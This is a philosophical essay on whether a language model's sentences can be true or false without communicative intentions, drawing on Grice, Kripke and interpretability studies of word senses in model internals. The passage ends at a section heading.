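# Whether the truth of a language model's sentence can be judged without knowing how the model produced it

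## The question, and the steps from a string to a truth value

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, much of which reads as statements of fact. People rely on some of these statements, dispute others, and call them true or false, much as they do with statements made by people. Philosophers of language disagree about whether this practice is right. According to one influential theory, words mean something on a given occasion only if somebody intends to communicate something by them. On this theory, if language models have no such intentions, their output is neither true nor false, however closely it resembles English. According to rival theories, the words keep their ordinary meaning whatever produced them, and a reader can check them against the facts. The dispute matters in practice because hardly any reader knows how a model arrived at a particular sentence.

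*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts a friend the same sentence. Suppose that a language model outputs it too. The standard axioms of arithmetic are named after the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but it was Kurt Gödel who proved, in 1931, that no such list of axioms, if consistent, settles every question about the whole numbers.

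Luke's message is therefore false, but most people would say the ants' trail is not, because the ants have said nothing. A passer-by who reads the trail as a sentence supplies its meaning. It is harder to tell whether the model's output is a false statement like Luke's or a pattern like the ants' that only looks like one.

A string has to mean something before it can be false. Stone and Stojnić (2026) observe in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that when people accuse a chatbot of "hallucinating" a book or a court case, they assume that its text could have referred to a real one. People who praise chatbots also assume that the output has meaning. The journalist Ezra Klein, for example, reported that GPT-5 had found him almost a dozen camps for his children, "all of them real", and that he had enrolled them in one. The assumption could still be wrong. Hattiangadi and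 Schoubye (2025) hold in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that expressions have no literal meaning without a communicative intention (a speaker's intention to get something across to an audience by having that intention recognised), though they accept that people pick up true beliefs from chatbots.

### What can be true or false

A sentence's truth condition is how the world must be for the sentence to be true. For "Madrid is the capital of Spain", an example from Stone and Stojnić, the condition is that Spain's capital is Madrid. A sentence's truth value is either true or false, and we can know the condition without knowing the value. Anyone can say what it would take for "The number of trees in Spain is even" to be true, but nobody knows whether it is true.

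The word "sentence" can mean a type, which is a repeatable item of the language, or an inscription, which is a particular occurrence of a type. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman imagines leaving his daughter a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two word types and four word inscriptions. Philosophers usually call an inscription a "token", but engineers use that word for the units of text that a model processes, so this report uses "inscription" to avoid confusion.

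Which type an inscription belongs to depends on its language as well as its shape. The letters c-a-r spell a word for a vehicle in English and a word meaning "because" in French. Stone and Stojnić therefore separate the string, a sequence of characters, from the English sentence that the string may or may not be. Everyone agrees that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, can output the string "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but they disagree about whether that output is the English sentence.

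Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. "Madrid" refers to a city, and "Peano" in Luke's message refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words in a model's output refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything by them. Stone and Stojnić likewise set aside whether Claude means anything by its output. Both decisions draw on an older distinction between sentence meaning, which is what the words express by the conventions of the language, and speaker meaning, which is what the person using them wants to convey. A dinner guest who says it is getting late may want to convey that she would like to go home, but her remark is true if it is getting late, whether or not she wants to leave. A model with nothing of its own to convey might therefore still output true sentences. That depends on whether conventions alone can fix what a sentence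 means on an occasion, or a speaker's intentions are also needed.

Of these things, sentence types are poor candidates for being true or false. If a patient says "I am ill" truly and her doctor says it falsely, the type would have to be true and false at once. P. F. Strawson concluded in "On Referring" (1950) that meaning belongs to the sentence, while truth and falsity belong to a use of it on a particular occasion. Cohen (2008), in *Strawson*, explains that this leaves room for meaningful sentences whose uses have no truth value. One example is "The king of France is bald". France has no king, so on Strawson's view anyone who uses the sentence today refers to nobody and says something neither true nor false. On Bertrand Russell's theory, which Strawson was attacking, what they say is false.

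Strawson also held that people refer by using expressions, and that referring "is not something an expression does". If that is right, a string that nobody uses cannot be true, and a model's output needs a user, who might be the model, its developers or the reader. Cohen objects that Strawson's case for missing truth values relies on words like "she" and "now", where a listener must know what the speaker is picking out. If a description contains no such words, the truth value of an inscription should not vary with the occasion. "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" comes close to being such a sentence, which is some reason to think it could have a truth value without a user once its words have meanings. This leaves open how the words get those meanings.

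In the logic of demonstratives that David Kaplan developed in the 1970s, a sentence is true or false relative to a context, which supplies an agent (the person "I" picks out), a time, a place and a possible world. Nobody has to utter the sentence in that context. For example, "I am not speaking now" is true relative to a context whose agent is silent, although anyone who said it aloud would say something false.

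Many philosophers attribute truth first to something more abstract than a sentence, the proposition that the sentence expresses on an occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the things that different people can believe or doubt in common, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. Suppose Smith, in London, sees rain and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, believes that it is raining because of yesterday's weather report, but it is sunny there. The two would use the same words, but Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they must believe different propositions. Gottlob Frege, who called propositions "thoughts", held that a thought can be true even if no one grasps it.

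A string's origin cannot change the truth value of the proposition it expresses, unless that proposition is about how some string came about. The proposition that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete is false, and it would be false if no ant, student or model had ever produced the string. The origin can only help determine whether the string expresses a proposition, and which one.

### How a language model produces text

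A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes the procedure. The program turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that locates the token in a space of many dimensions. It passes the vectors through the layers of a neural network, where each vector takes on information from the surrounding tokens, so that "play" in "the children play" ends up with different numbers from "play" in "theatrical play". The network uses the result to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Given "Peano proved that arithmetic is", it might assign a high probability to "incomplete" and a lower one to "consistent". The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole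 string is the product of the probabilities at each step: P(Peano, proved, that) = P(Peano) × P(proved | Peano) × P(that | Peano, proved), where the upright bar means "given". The network's numerical settings, called weights, come from training. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that in pretraining the network predicts the next token across a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In posttraining, developers train it further on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless.

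Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. The inference leaves out posttraining, and the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does. Similarly, an account of a model's output in terms of tokens and probabilities leaves open whether the output means anything, just as an account of Luke's thumbs moving over his phone would leave open whether what he typed means anything.

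### What "mechanism" can stand for

Whether the mechanism behind a string matters to its truth is really several questions, because "mechanism" can stand for at least four things.

"How the model produced it" can refer to the history of the training text. People wrote sentences about Peano, and some of those sentences ended up in the model's training data. On the causal-historical account of names, a name refers to whatever its chain of past uses leads back to, so this history may be what makes the model's "Peano" refer to Peano.

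Internal processing is the network's calculation between prompt and output. Millière and Buckner note that philosophers of science use "mechanism" for an organised system of components whose activities produce a phenomenon. In a neural network, the relevant system is usually a "circuit", the part of the network that causes a given behaviour.

Another factor is aims and intentions, which may belong to the model, if it has any, or to its developers or users. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* bases its argument mostly on these. It argues that a thermostat whose display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, even though the thermostat intends nothing, because its designers built it to do that. Marks whose origin involves no suitable purpose, like the ants' trail, can at best be interpreted as true or false. On this argument, language models are like the thermostat, since their designers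 meant them to answer questions with true sentences.

Reliability, the tendency of a process to produce truths more often than falsehoods, is also distinct. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two origins for the string "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". In one case it comes from a calibrated laboratory assay, with logs and standards that would expose an error. In the other, a model with access only to text produces it because such numbers fit the genre. Reynolds argues that the truth conditions are the same in both cases, but the route by which the claim became available differs.

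Luke's message helps to sort these out. His word "Peano" has a history that leads back to Peano, and he intends to say something about the man. His method is poor, because he is repeating the only article he has read on the subject, a short one that was wrong. His message is still false, and so it has a truth value. Reliability therefore looks irrelevant to whether a string has a truth value, though it matters a good deal to whether anyone should believe the string. The history of the text, the internal processing and the intentions are harder to dismiss.

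### Dependence and inspection

The dependence question is whether the way a string was produced helps determine whether it has a truth value, and which one. The inspection question is whether someone judging the string has to find out how it was produced. People easily confuse the two questions, but the answers can differ.

A banknote is genuine because the central bank issued it, and a forger's copy is still a forgery even if it matches a real note exactly. A shopper who gets a note in her change does not trace where it came from. She glances at it, perhaps tilts it to see the hologram, and accepts it. She is nearly always right because nearly all notes in circulation are genuine, but a glance would not be enough in a town full of good forgeries.

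Truth in a model's output could work the same way. If a string has a meaning only because people wrote the training text, or only because designers meant the system to give true answers, then the answer to the dependence question would be yes. But a reader would still not need to investigate either fact each time, just as Luke's friend can tell that his message is wrong without looking into his reading. It would be enough that strings on a chatbot's screen normally have such an origin.

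The reverse combination is also possible. If the words have their usual meaning, the truth of "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" depends on the sample, regardless of what printed the sentence. A doctor who cannot measure the lead herself still has good reason to ask whether the figure came from an assay or from a text-only model. The origin gives her evidence about whether the sentence is true, but it isn't part of what makes it true. So when careful people ask how a model arrived at an answer, this does not show that the answer's truth depends on how the model arrived at it.

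### From string to truth value

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give a formal account of how a person's question leads to a truth value. The question becomes a prompt, the model turns the prompt into an output string, the user interprets the string as expressing one or more propositions, and each proposition is true or false of the actual world. Getting from the output string to a truth value takes four steps, and how the model produced the string might matter at some of them but not others.

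The string has to consist of words. For convenience, Mandelkern and Linzen count any instance of a string of symbols as a word, meaningful or not, so models output words by definition. This moves the dispute to whether the words mean anything. In the fuller sense, a word belongs to a language. On most people's view, the ants' trail contains no words in this sense, though it has the shape of an English sentence, just as "car" on a French page has the shape of an English noun but isn't one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that expressions by themselves are only physical objects or events, so something has to give them significance. They argue that speakers' intentions and other attitudes must be part of what does so. Stone and Stojnić look instead to the social conventions and mechanical processing that they think already underlie human speech.

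The words also have to refer, and this step can affect both whether a string gets a truth value and which one it gets. Everything substantive that Luke believes about Peano comes from a single mistaken sentence, and his belief actually fits Gödel. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's belief when Luke uses it, his message would be about Gödel and true. Mandelkern and Linzen consider the message plainly false, and conclude that his word refers to Peano despite what he believes.

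Context has to supply whatever the words leave open. The sentence about Peano leaves little open, but "He proved it here", though grammatical, expresses no proposition until something supplies a man, a theorem and a place. When Luke sends such a message, his friend can identify them from Luke's surroundings and what he has in mind. It is less clear what would determine them when a model outputs the same sentence.

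The last step is to compare the proposition with the world. Floridi and colleagues treat a proposition P as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, in which it holds. P is true exactly when the actual world, w*, is in that set (w* ∈ P). Peano did not prove that arithmetic is incomplete, so the actual world is not in the set and the proposition is false. This comparison does not depend on whether an ant, a phone or a neural network produced the string. Floridi and colleagues accordingly distinguish hallucination from falsehood. They count a proposition as a hallucination when a well-informed person could not have drawn it from reliable human sources. A hallucination can therefore be true by luck, and a sentence that follows its sources faithfully can be false because the sources are mistaken. For a string such as "I worked this out step by step", however, the model's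 own processing is part of the world with which a reader has to compare it.

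## Whether words need an intention behind them to mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that chatbots output nothing meaningful has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A string has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain communicative intentions and related attitudes, such as beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Large language models do not have these intentions and attitudes.
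3. So the strings that large language models output have no literal meaning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that Claude's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true must reject at least one premise. If the argument is sound, how a string was produced determines whether it can be true or false at all. Luke's sentence about Peano would be false, while the same sentence from a model would have no truth value.

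### Where the demand for intentions comes from

The idea that meaning depends on intention owes most to the philosopher Paul Grice's article "Meaning" (1957). According to Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect her audience through their recognition of that intention. A man who comes home and drops a wet umbrella in the hall may lead his wife to believe that it is raining, but he has not told her so. If he holds the umbrella up as she is leaving without a coat, he means something by it, because he is relying on her to see that he wants her to know it is raining.

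This is an account of speaker meaning. Grice also hoped to explain sentence meaning in terms of speaker meaning, and later philosophers, as Stone and Stojnić recount, brought intentions into nearly every part of the theory of language. One of them was Kaplan, who argued in 1990 that a speaker's intention settles even which word she has produced. "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" could be about a noise or about sports equipment, because English has two words with this spelling. The word for the noise began as an imitation of a sound, and the word for the equipment goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand. On Kaplan's view, the sentence contains whichever word the writer intended to use. Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer (2020) also hold that intending to use a term for a particular thing is itself a communicative intention of Grice's kind.

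If this is right, we must know someone's communicative intentions before we can say which words she has produced, or whether she has produced any. A string from a model without intentions would then not consist of words, so it could not be true or false.

### Bats and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous sentences to support their view that words need an intention behind them to mean anything. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she could be talking about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" could mean that Frank used the briefcase as a weapon or that the boy was carrying it. They argue that in both cases, what the speaker literally said depends on what she intended to convey.

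In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most persuasive example, Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see that, so they naturally take her to be talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If her listeners' interpretation determined what her words meant, it would be true. The obvious explanation for that judgment is that she meant the animal.

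Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for an exception, which they think is rare among people. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker had in mind, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and her "bat" then means whatever the speaker meant. A language model is in something like this position all the time, since it also passes on words from other people's text. But Sita is repeating one speaker, while a model's training text contains "bat" in both senses from a vast number of writers, so no one person's intention could decide which sense the model's "bat" has.

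These examples show at most that intentions determine which of a string's existing meanings applies. Plenty of sentences, like the one about Peano, are hardly ambiguous, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a further argument to cover words in general. They start from the philosopher David Lewis's observation that there are infinitely many possible languages, and a given string could mean something different in each. Linguistic conventions determine which meanings are standard in a community, but conventions are arbitrary and can change, as they have for "awful" and "bully". Something must therefore connect a particular utterance with one set of conventions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention does this. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it can be about the storage space of a car. Which of these Sita says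 depends on which variety of English she intends to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not think that intention is enough by itself. Sita cannot say the sentence to Canadians in Toronto and mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her. But she does not have to think about conventions as she speaks, because the intentions they require can be implicit. An implicit intention consists in connections between a speaker's internal representations and her behaviour. Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat". If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to say something about an animal, even if she never considered the other meaning.

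The general argument is weaker than the examples. The shape of a string doesn't make it English, so something else must, but this need not be an intention the producer has at the time. A string might be English because of where its words came from, just as a banknote is genuine because of who issued it.

### Slips of the tongue and a misdirected text

Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning needs intentions, for people as well as for chatbots. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue she says "Rats belong to the family felidae". She did not intend to use the word "rats" with any meaning. If words got their meanings from speakers' intentions to use them, her sentence should be meaningless, or perhaps a true sentence about cats. But it is false, and she would lose the point even if everyone in the room realised she had misspoken.

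Stone and Stojnić also describe a Dr X, who accidentally sends a nurse a text message meant for his child, who has a test at school. It says "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse goes ahead with a patient's test at four, she can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions. On another occasion, Dr X points at a hospital room and tells the nurse that "she" should have her medication in two hours. He does not know that the patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. The nurse treats the wrong patient at the wrong time, but again she has done what he said. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to tell her that the doctor's words had no meaning and that she was under an illusion.

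The slip is the stronger case, because "rats" has no conventional meaning on which the sentence is about cats. It shows that a word can have its ordinary meaning even when the speaker did not intend to use that word. The message is weaker evidence, because "the test" could refer to either test. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the message was about the school test and that the nurse misunderstood it, just as Sita's listeners misunderstood her remark about the bat.

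However, the contestant and the doctor were both trying to communicate something in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore fall back on a weaker requirement, that a speaker must intend to speak a particular language. The conventions of that language would then give her words their meanings, including words she utters by mistake. Hattiangadi and Schoubye already accept that such a general intention may be needed to settle which language someone is speaking. A model with no intentions would fail this requirement too. To show that its output could still be meaningful, Stone and Stojnić have to explain what else could turn a string into words.

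### Lexical selection

Their explanation draws on psychologists' models of how people speak. A speaker starts with a message that is not yet in words. A concept in the message, such as that of a dog, activates an entry in her mental lexicon, her store of known words. The activation spreads to related entries, such as "cat", "bark" and "bone". A step called lexical selection then picks the most active entry, which triggers the processes that supply the grammar, the sounds and finally the movements of the mouth. All of this is unconscious, and different stages lead to different errors. If the wrong entry is selected, the speaker says "tennis bat" when she wanted "tennis racket". If the right sounds end up in the wrong places, "big feet" comes out as "fig beet".

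Stone and Stojnić argue that the selected entry determines which word a person has produced. The contestant said "rats" because the entry for "rats" was selected. Two people use the same word if the entries they selected go back, through the speakers they learned it from, to the same coining. If a wave leaves marks in the sand in the shape of "Spain", the marks are not a word, because no entry was selected. Once a string consists of words, the conventions of the language give them their meanings, and the speaker need not do anything more.

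This also provides another explanation of Sita's mistake. She thought she saw an animal, so her concept of the animal activated the entry for the animal word. She produced that word, and her sentence was false. Her case can't show whether intention or lexical selection fixes the meaning, because the two agree in it, as they usually do. In a slip they differ, and we judge the sentence by the word the speaker selected.

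Stone and Stojnić think that training gives a language model a substitute for the human mental lexicon. Early in training, the vectors that the network computes for different occurrences of "racket" differ only in small, random ways. Training then pushes the vector in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when the neighbours are words like "din" and "banging", because this improves the network's predictions. The network ends up with distinct patterns that affect what it outputs, and these patterns exist because people used two different words spelled "racket" in the training text.

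Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot can produce English simply by acting in accord with the conventions of English. On Lewis's account, taking part in a convention requires people to coordinate with one another intentionally, so it might seem that a chatbot takes no part in the conventions of English and cannot produce it. Stone and Stojnić compare the chatbot to a chess program, which does not intend to follow the rules of chess but still makes chess moves, because its programmers built it to carry out the right calculations.

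People build chess programs in order to play chess, and that purpose may be what makes the output a move, so the comparison is not decisive. An example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggests that fitting the rules is not enough. The table showing when "A and B" is true also describes an AND-gate, a circuit component whose ones and zeros may stand for high and low voltage. The same structure can fit many different things. The history of a model's words must therefore be what connects its output with English in particular, and the chess example leaves that history out.

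Stone and Stojnić present their standard for meaningful text as a low one. They imagine three chatbots that produce the same dialogue: one relies on hidden human workers, another joins passages from a collection of texts, and the last is an ordinary language model. On their account, all three produce meaningful text, and a critic can assess it in the same way. The mechanism still matters, because a program that prints random characters does not select words. If it happened to print "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the string would by their standard be no more an English sentence than the marks in the sand. They also accept that a model may occasionally malfunction and output a different word from the one it appears to output, or no word at all.

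On this view, whether a string can be true or false depends partly on how it was produced, because it needs the right sort of internal processing and history. But a reader normally doesn't have to inspect that process to judge whether a sentence is true. If language models generally select words, she can assume that the model did so in the case in front of her.

### Whether a model has only one vector for "bat"

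Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that models lack even implicit intentions, largely because of how models process text. Their most specific argument uses the word "bat". Each token has a single numerical label, so they say "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about an animal or about cricket. If the model's internal state is the same in both cases, it cannot be an intention to talk about one rather than the other.

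This is true only of the first stage of processing. The starting vector is generic, as Millière and Buckner put it, and the later layers adapt it to the context, as in the earlier example of "play". *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) contrasts such context-dependent vectors with those of word2vec, an older system that stores a single fixed vector for each word. On one analysis, the fixed vector for "bank" is approximately a weighted average of vectors for its different senses:

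v(bank) ≈ p₁ · v(finance) + p₂ · v(river) + p₃ · v(seat)

The weights p₁, p₂ and p₃ reflect how common each sense is, and they add up to 1. A vector like this blends the senses, so it cannot show which one is relevant in a particular sentence. Current language models address this with a procedure called attention, which calculates how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in information from them.

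*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a language model separates the senses of a word. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as the "space" astronauts walk in and the "space" between someone's teeth. The researchers ran the sentences through GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first one's activity into a small number of active features chosen from a large set, and checked whether the most active feature was the same for both occurrences of the word. When the meanings differed, the most active feature differed more often in the deeper layers than in the early ones, and more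 often in the output of attention than in other parts of the same layer. This comparison used only the pairs with different meanings, so some of the increase in deeper layers could be due to those layers responding more to any change of wording.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied GPT-2 small and two larger models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They compared the vectors for a word in pairs of sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". Their measure was cosine distance, which for two vectors a and b is

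d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. If a word had only one vector, the distance would be 0 in every layer. In Qwen, the largest of the three models, the median distance for words with unrelated meanings was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late ones. The distance also peaked in the middle layers of the other two models.

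Moving a word to a different position also changes its vector, so Scott and colleagues ran a control on Llama. They measured the distance between the two vectors for "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and did the same for other reordered sentences. In the middle layers the median distance was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for words with unrelated meanings.

To find out whether these differences affect the output, the researchers took the vector for a word from one sentence, inserted it at the same position in the other sentence and let the network continue. They then compared the ten tokens that the network rated most likely to come next with its predictions for the sentence that the vector came from. Between 23% and 34% of the tokens matched after swaps in the early layers, between 66% and 79% after swaps in the middle layers, and about 95% after swaps in the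 late layers. The middle-layer figures are better evidence than the late-layer figure that the differences influence what the model does. The network calculates its next prediction from the final vector at that position, so a swap near the end is almost bound to change the prediction to match.

These results refute the claim that a model has one vector for "bat" whatever the word means, but it is less certain how well they isolate meaning. The sentences in a pair usually differ in most of their other words, whereas the reordered sentences in the control contain the same words, so part of the distance could reflect a change of topic rather than sense. Comparing uses of a word in the same sense across unrelated sentences would help to separate the two. The models also read from left to right, so in the test sentence "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes too late to influence the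 vector for "bank".

Another gap is that both studies examined how a model handles a word already in the text, whereas Stone and Stojnić's account is about which word a model selects when it produces text. Stone and Stojnić cite two earlier studies of word senses, but these examined BERT, a model built to analyse text rather than write replies. The gap is smaller than it seems, because a chatbot adds each token it produces to the text and then processes it like any other. If it outputs "bat" in an answer about flying mammals, the context-dependent vector for that word helps determine how the sentence continues.

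### From separate senses to intentions

A network can distinguish two senses of a word without intending to convey either. Millière and Buckner give three conditions for an internal state to represent something. First, the state must carry information about the thing, which researchers test by training a simple classifier, or probe, to read that information from the network's activity. Second, the network must use the information, which they test by altering the state and checking whether the output changes as expected. Third, there must be a standard by which the state can be wrong, which requires a theory of what the state is supposed to do. Scott and colleagues' swaps are evidence about whether the network uses the information, but no experiment of this type can supply the standard.

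This matters because Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intentions are representations that lead to speech. Sita's remark is about an animal because a thought about an animal caused it. A model's remark also has an internal cause, which differs depending on the sense of "bat". The disagreement is about whether this cause is about bats, or only about the words that tend to appear near "bat" in text.

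Some of their other arguments also concern only the early stages of processing. They point out that tokens often don't match units of meaning. A common method builds the vocabulary by merging characters that frequently occur together, so the vocabulary may include "ea", and information about where the meaningful parts begin and end is lost. But people face a similar problem. As Stone and Stojnić note, "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it", so a listener has to work out where the words are. Models have also had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", which may reach the network as "str", "aw" and "berry". In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare this to a limitation of perception and say that it tells us little about what the model can do with the information it receives.

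Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that networks of the same design can process protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in them indicates that their vectors stand for language. But this argument is about the design, and Millière and Buckner distinguish evidence about untrained models from evidence about trained ones. A network trained on English text has very different weights from one trained on proteins, even if the two started out the same.

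Stone and Stojnić have better reasons for doubting that chatbots have communicative intentions. In posttraining, developers adjust a chatbot to favour text that scores well on a reward model, a program that predicts how human raters would judge a reply. The reward model scores texts, not propositions, so it could favour replies that begin with "Yes", whatever they go on to say. Philosophers also commonly hold that someone who intends to do something is committed to doing it and stops weighing alternatives, and it is unclear whether a system that looks for the highest-scoring text is ever committed in this way. Finally, Grice's intentions are about what a particular listener will recognise, whereas a reward model reflects the combined preferences of many raters. These reasons don't prove that communicative intentions could not develop during training, but they do mean that anyone who claims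 they have developed needs evidence.

### The case that models do have intentions

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions, has beliefs and desires, and plans what to do. They start from the everyday observation that if you ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. They then argue that anything that answers questions performs speech acts, that speech acts are actions, and that anything that performs actions has intentions, which set the goals of the actions and shape how it carries them out. They conclude that if you accept that ChatGPT answered your question, you should also accept that it has intentions.

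Cappelen and Dever treat answering questions as evidence of having a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. Similarly, a man standing over a corpse with a knife might be innocent, but his position is still a good reason to suspect him. They apply the same reasoning to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook. In their view, it shows only what nobody doubted, that fluent answers could be misleading evidence of understanding.

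Cappelen and Dever also consider an opponent who grants that Claude answers questions but denies that it knows or intends anything. We normally infer what people know from the answers they give, as schools do with exams. They argue that refusing to do the same for Claude is special pleading unless Claude differs from people in a relevant way, and that this refusal makes Claude's long run of correct answers look like a fluke.

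As for the starting observation, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds, and would put the success rate at well over 99%. Hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has beliefs. Trails like the one the ants left do not actually occur, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly. They therefore see no need to begin with a model's internal workings, since people discovered that other people have minds without examining their brains.

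The success rate comes from experience with people, animals and household objects. Developers had not trained any of these on an enormous quantity of human writing to continue it as a person would, and fluent conversation is weaker evidence of a mind in a system built that way. Cappelen and Dever discuss a related worry, that people may be detecting human beings and only inferring that they have minds. They reply that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures that are nothing like us. But our willingness to attribute thoughts doesn't show how often we are right. And even if Claude has no knowledge, its correct answers need not be a fluke, since its training text must have included many statements that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

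Stone and Stojnić's main objection is that Cappelen and Dever do not say what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT, or where exactly Grice's account of such intentions goes wrong. Cappelen and Dever could answer that we credit one another with intentions every day without a theory of what they are. This is a fair point, but their principles lead only to intentions that set a goal and guide an action. Grice also requires the speaker to intend that the audience recognise what the speaker is trying to do. An answer to a question is evidence of that more complicated intention only if nothing could answer a question without it.

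Grzankowski and colleagues take a more moderate view. If you had corresponded with a pen friend for years and found her coherent and interested, you would conclude that she had a mind, and they think we should conclude the same about a chatbot until we have a specific reason not to. Two common objections are that models fail on slight variations of tasks they can do, and that a model's causal history explains its behaviour without referring to a mind. They find neither conclusive. However, they limit their conclusion to mental states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as beliefs and desires, and urge more caution about consciousness. Communicative intentions might be among these states if a system has an intention whenever attributing one to it best makes sense of its behaviour, but this is less likely if such intentions need the structure that Grice described.

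### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić sum up the whole dispute as a conflict between three claims:

- What chatbots output is meaningful.
- What chatbots output is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
- Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Each claim has some support, but any two rule out the third. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful. So do Emily Bender and her colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021 and attributed the appearance of meaning to readers' habit of looking for it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what readers supply "ersatz meaning". Cappelen and Dever instead reject the claim that chatbots lack intentions.

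Stone and Stojnić deny that intentions are necessary, and Millière and Buckner's survey describes several other philosophers who agree. Koch, for example, argues that a language model's design can play the role that intentions play when people pass on a name, and Pepp argues that passing on a name never required an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen don't take a side. They think that if reference requires an intention, it must be a very slight one, and they know of no clear argument that models could not have it.

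The claim that output needs an intention behind it to mean anything is the easiest of the three to give up, because the contestant's slip shows that a word can mean something the speaker did not intend. Those who give it up have to rely on the history of the words to explain what the output means. For "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to be true when Claude outputs it, "Madrid" has to be the name people use for the city, and it has to still refer to that city when a neural network trained on people's writing outputs it.

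## What names and kind terms in model output refer to

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) gives the best-known account of how a name stays attached to its bearer. Kripke rejected the description theory, on which a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it, because people often refer successfully with too little information or false information. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, quote his example of a man who has heard about Richard Feynman in the marketplace. The man knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, which is true of many people, and he can't remember who told him. He still refers to Feynman when he uses the name.

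According to Kripke, names spread along a chain that starts with an "initial baptism", in which someone names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Feynman's parents name their baby and talk about him to their friends, the friends mention him to other people, and the name eventually reaches the man in the marketplace. Kripke added the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, she does not meet this condition, and her "Napoleon" does not refer to the emperor.

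On this account, what is in a speaker's head is not enough to settle whom she refers to, because the chain may have begun long before she was born. If the account also covers language models, even a complete record of the network's calculations would not show who "Peano" refers to in its output, because that would depend on where the name came from.

Luke's message about Peano fits the account well, since his only substantive belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. A defender of the description theory might answer that Luke can work out something true of Peano alone, namely that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen borrow a reply from Kripke. If both men's contemporaries had known them as "Georg Kreisel", and the names we use had come later, Luke's belief about what people called Peano would also be false, but his message would still be about Peano.

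### Water, elms and beeches

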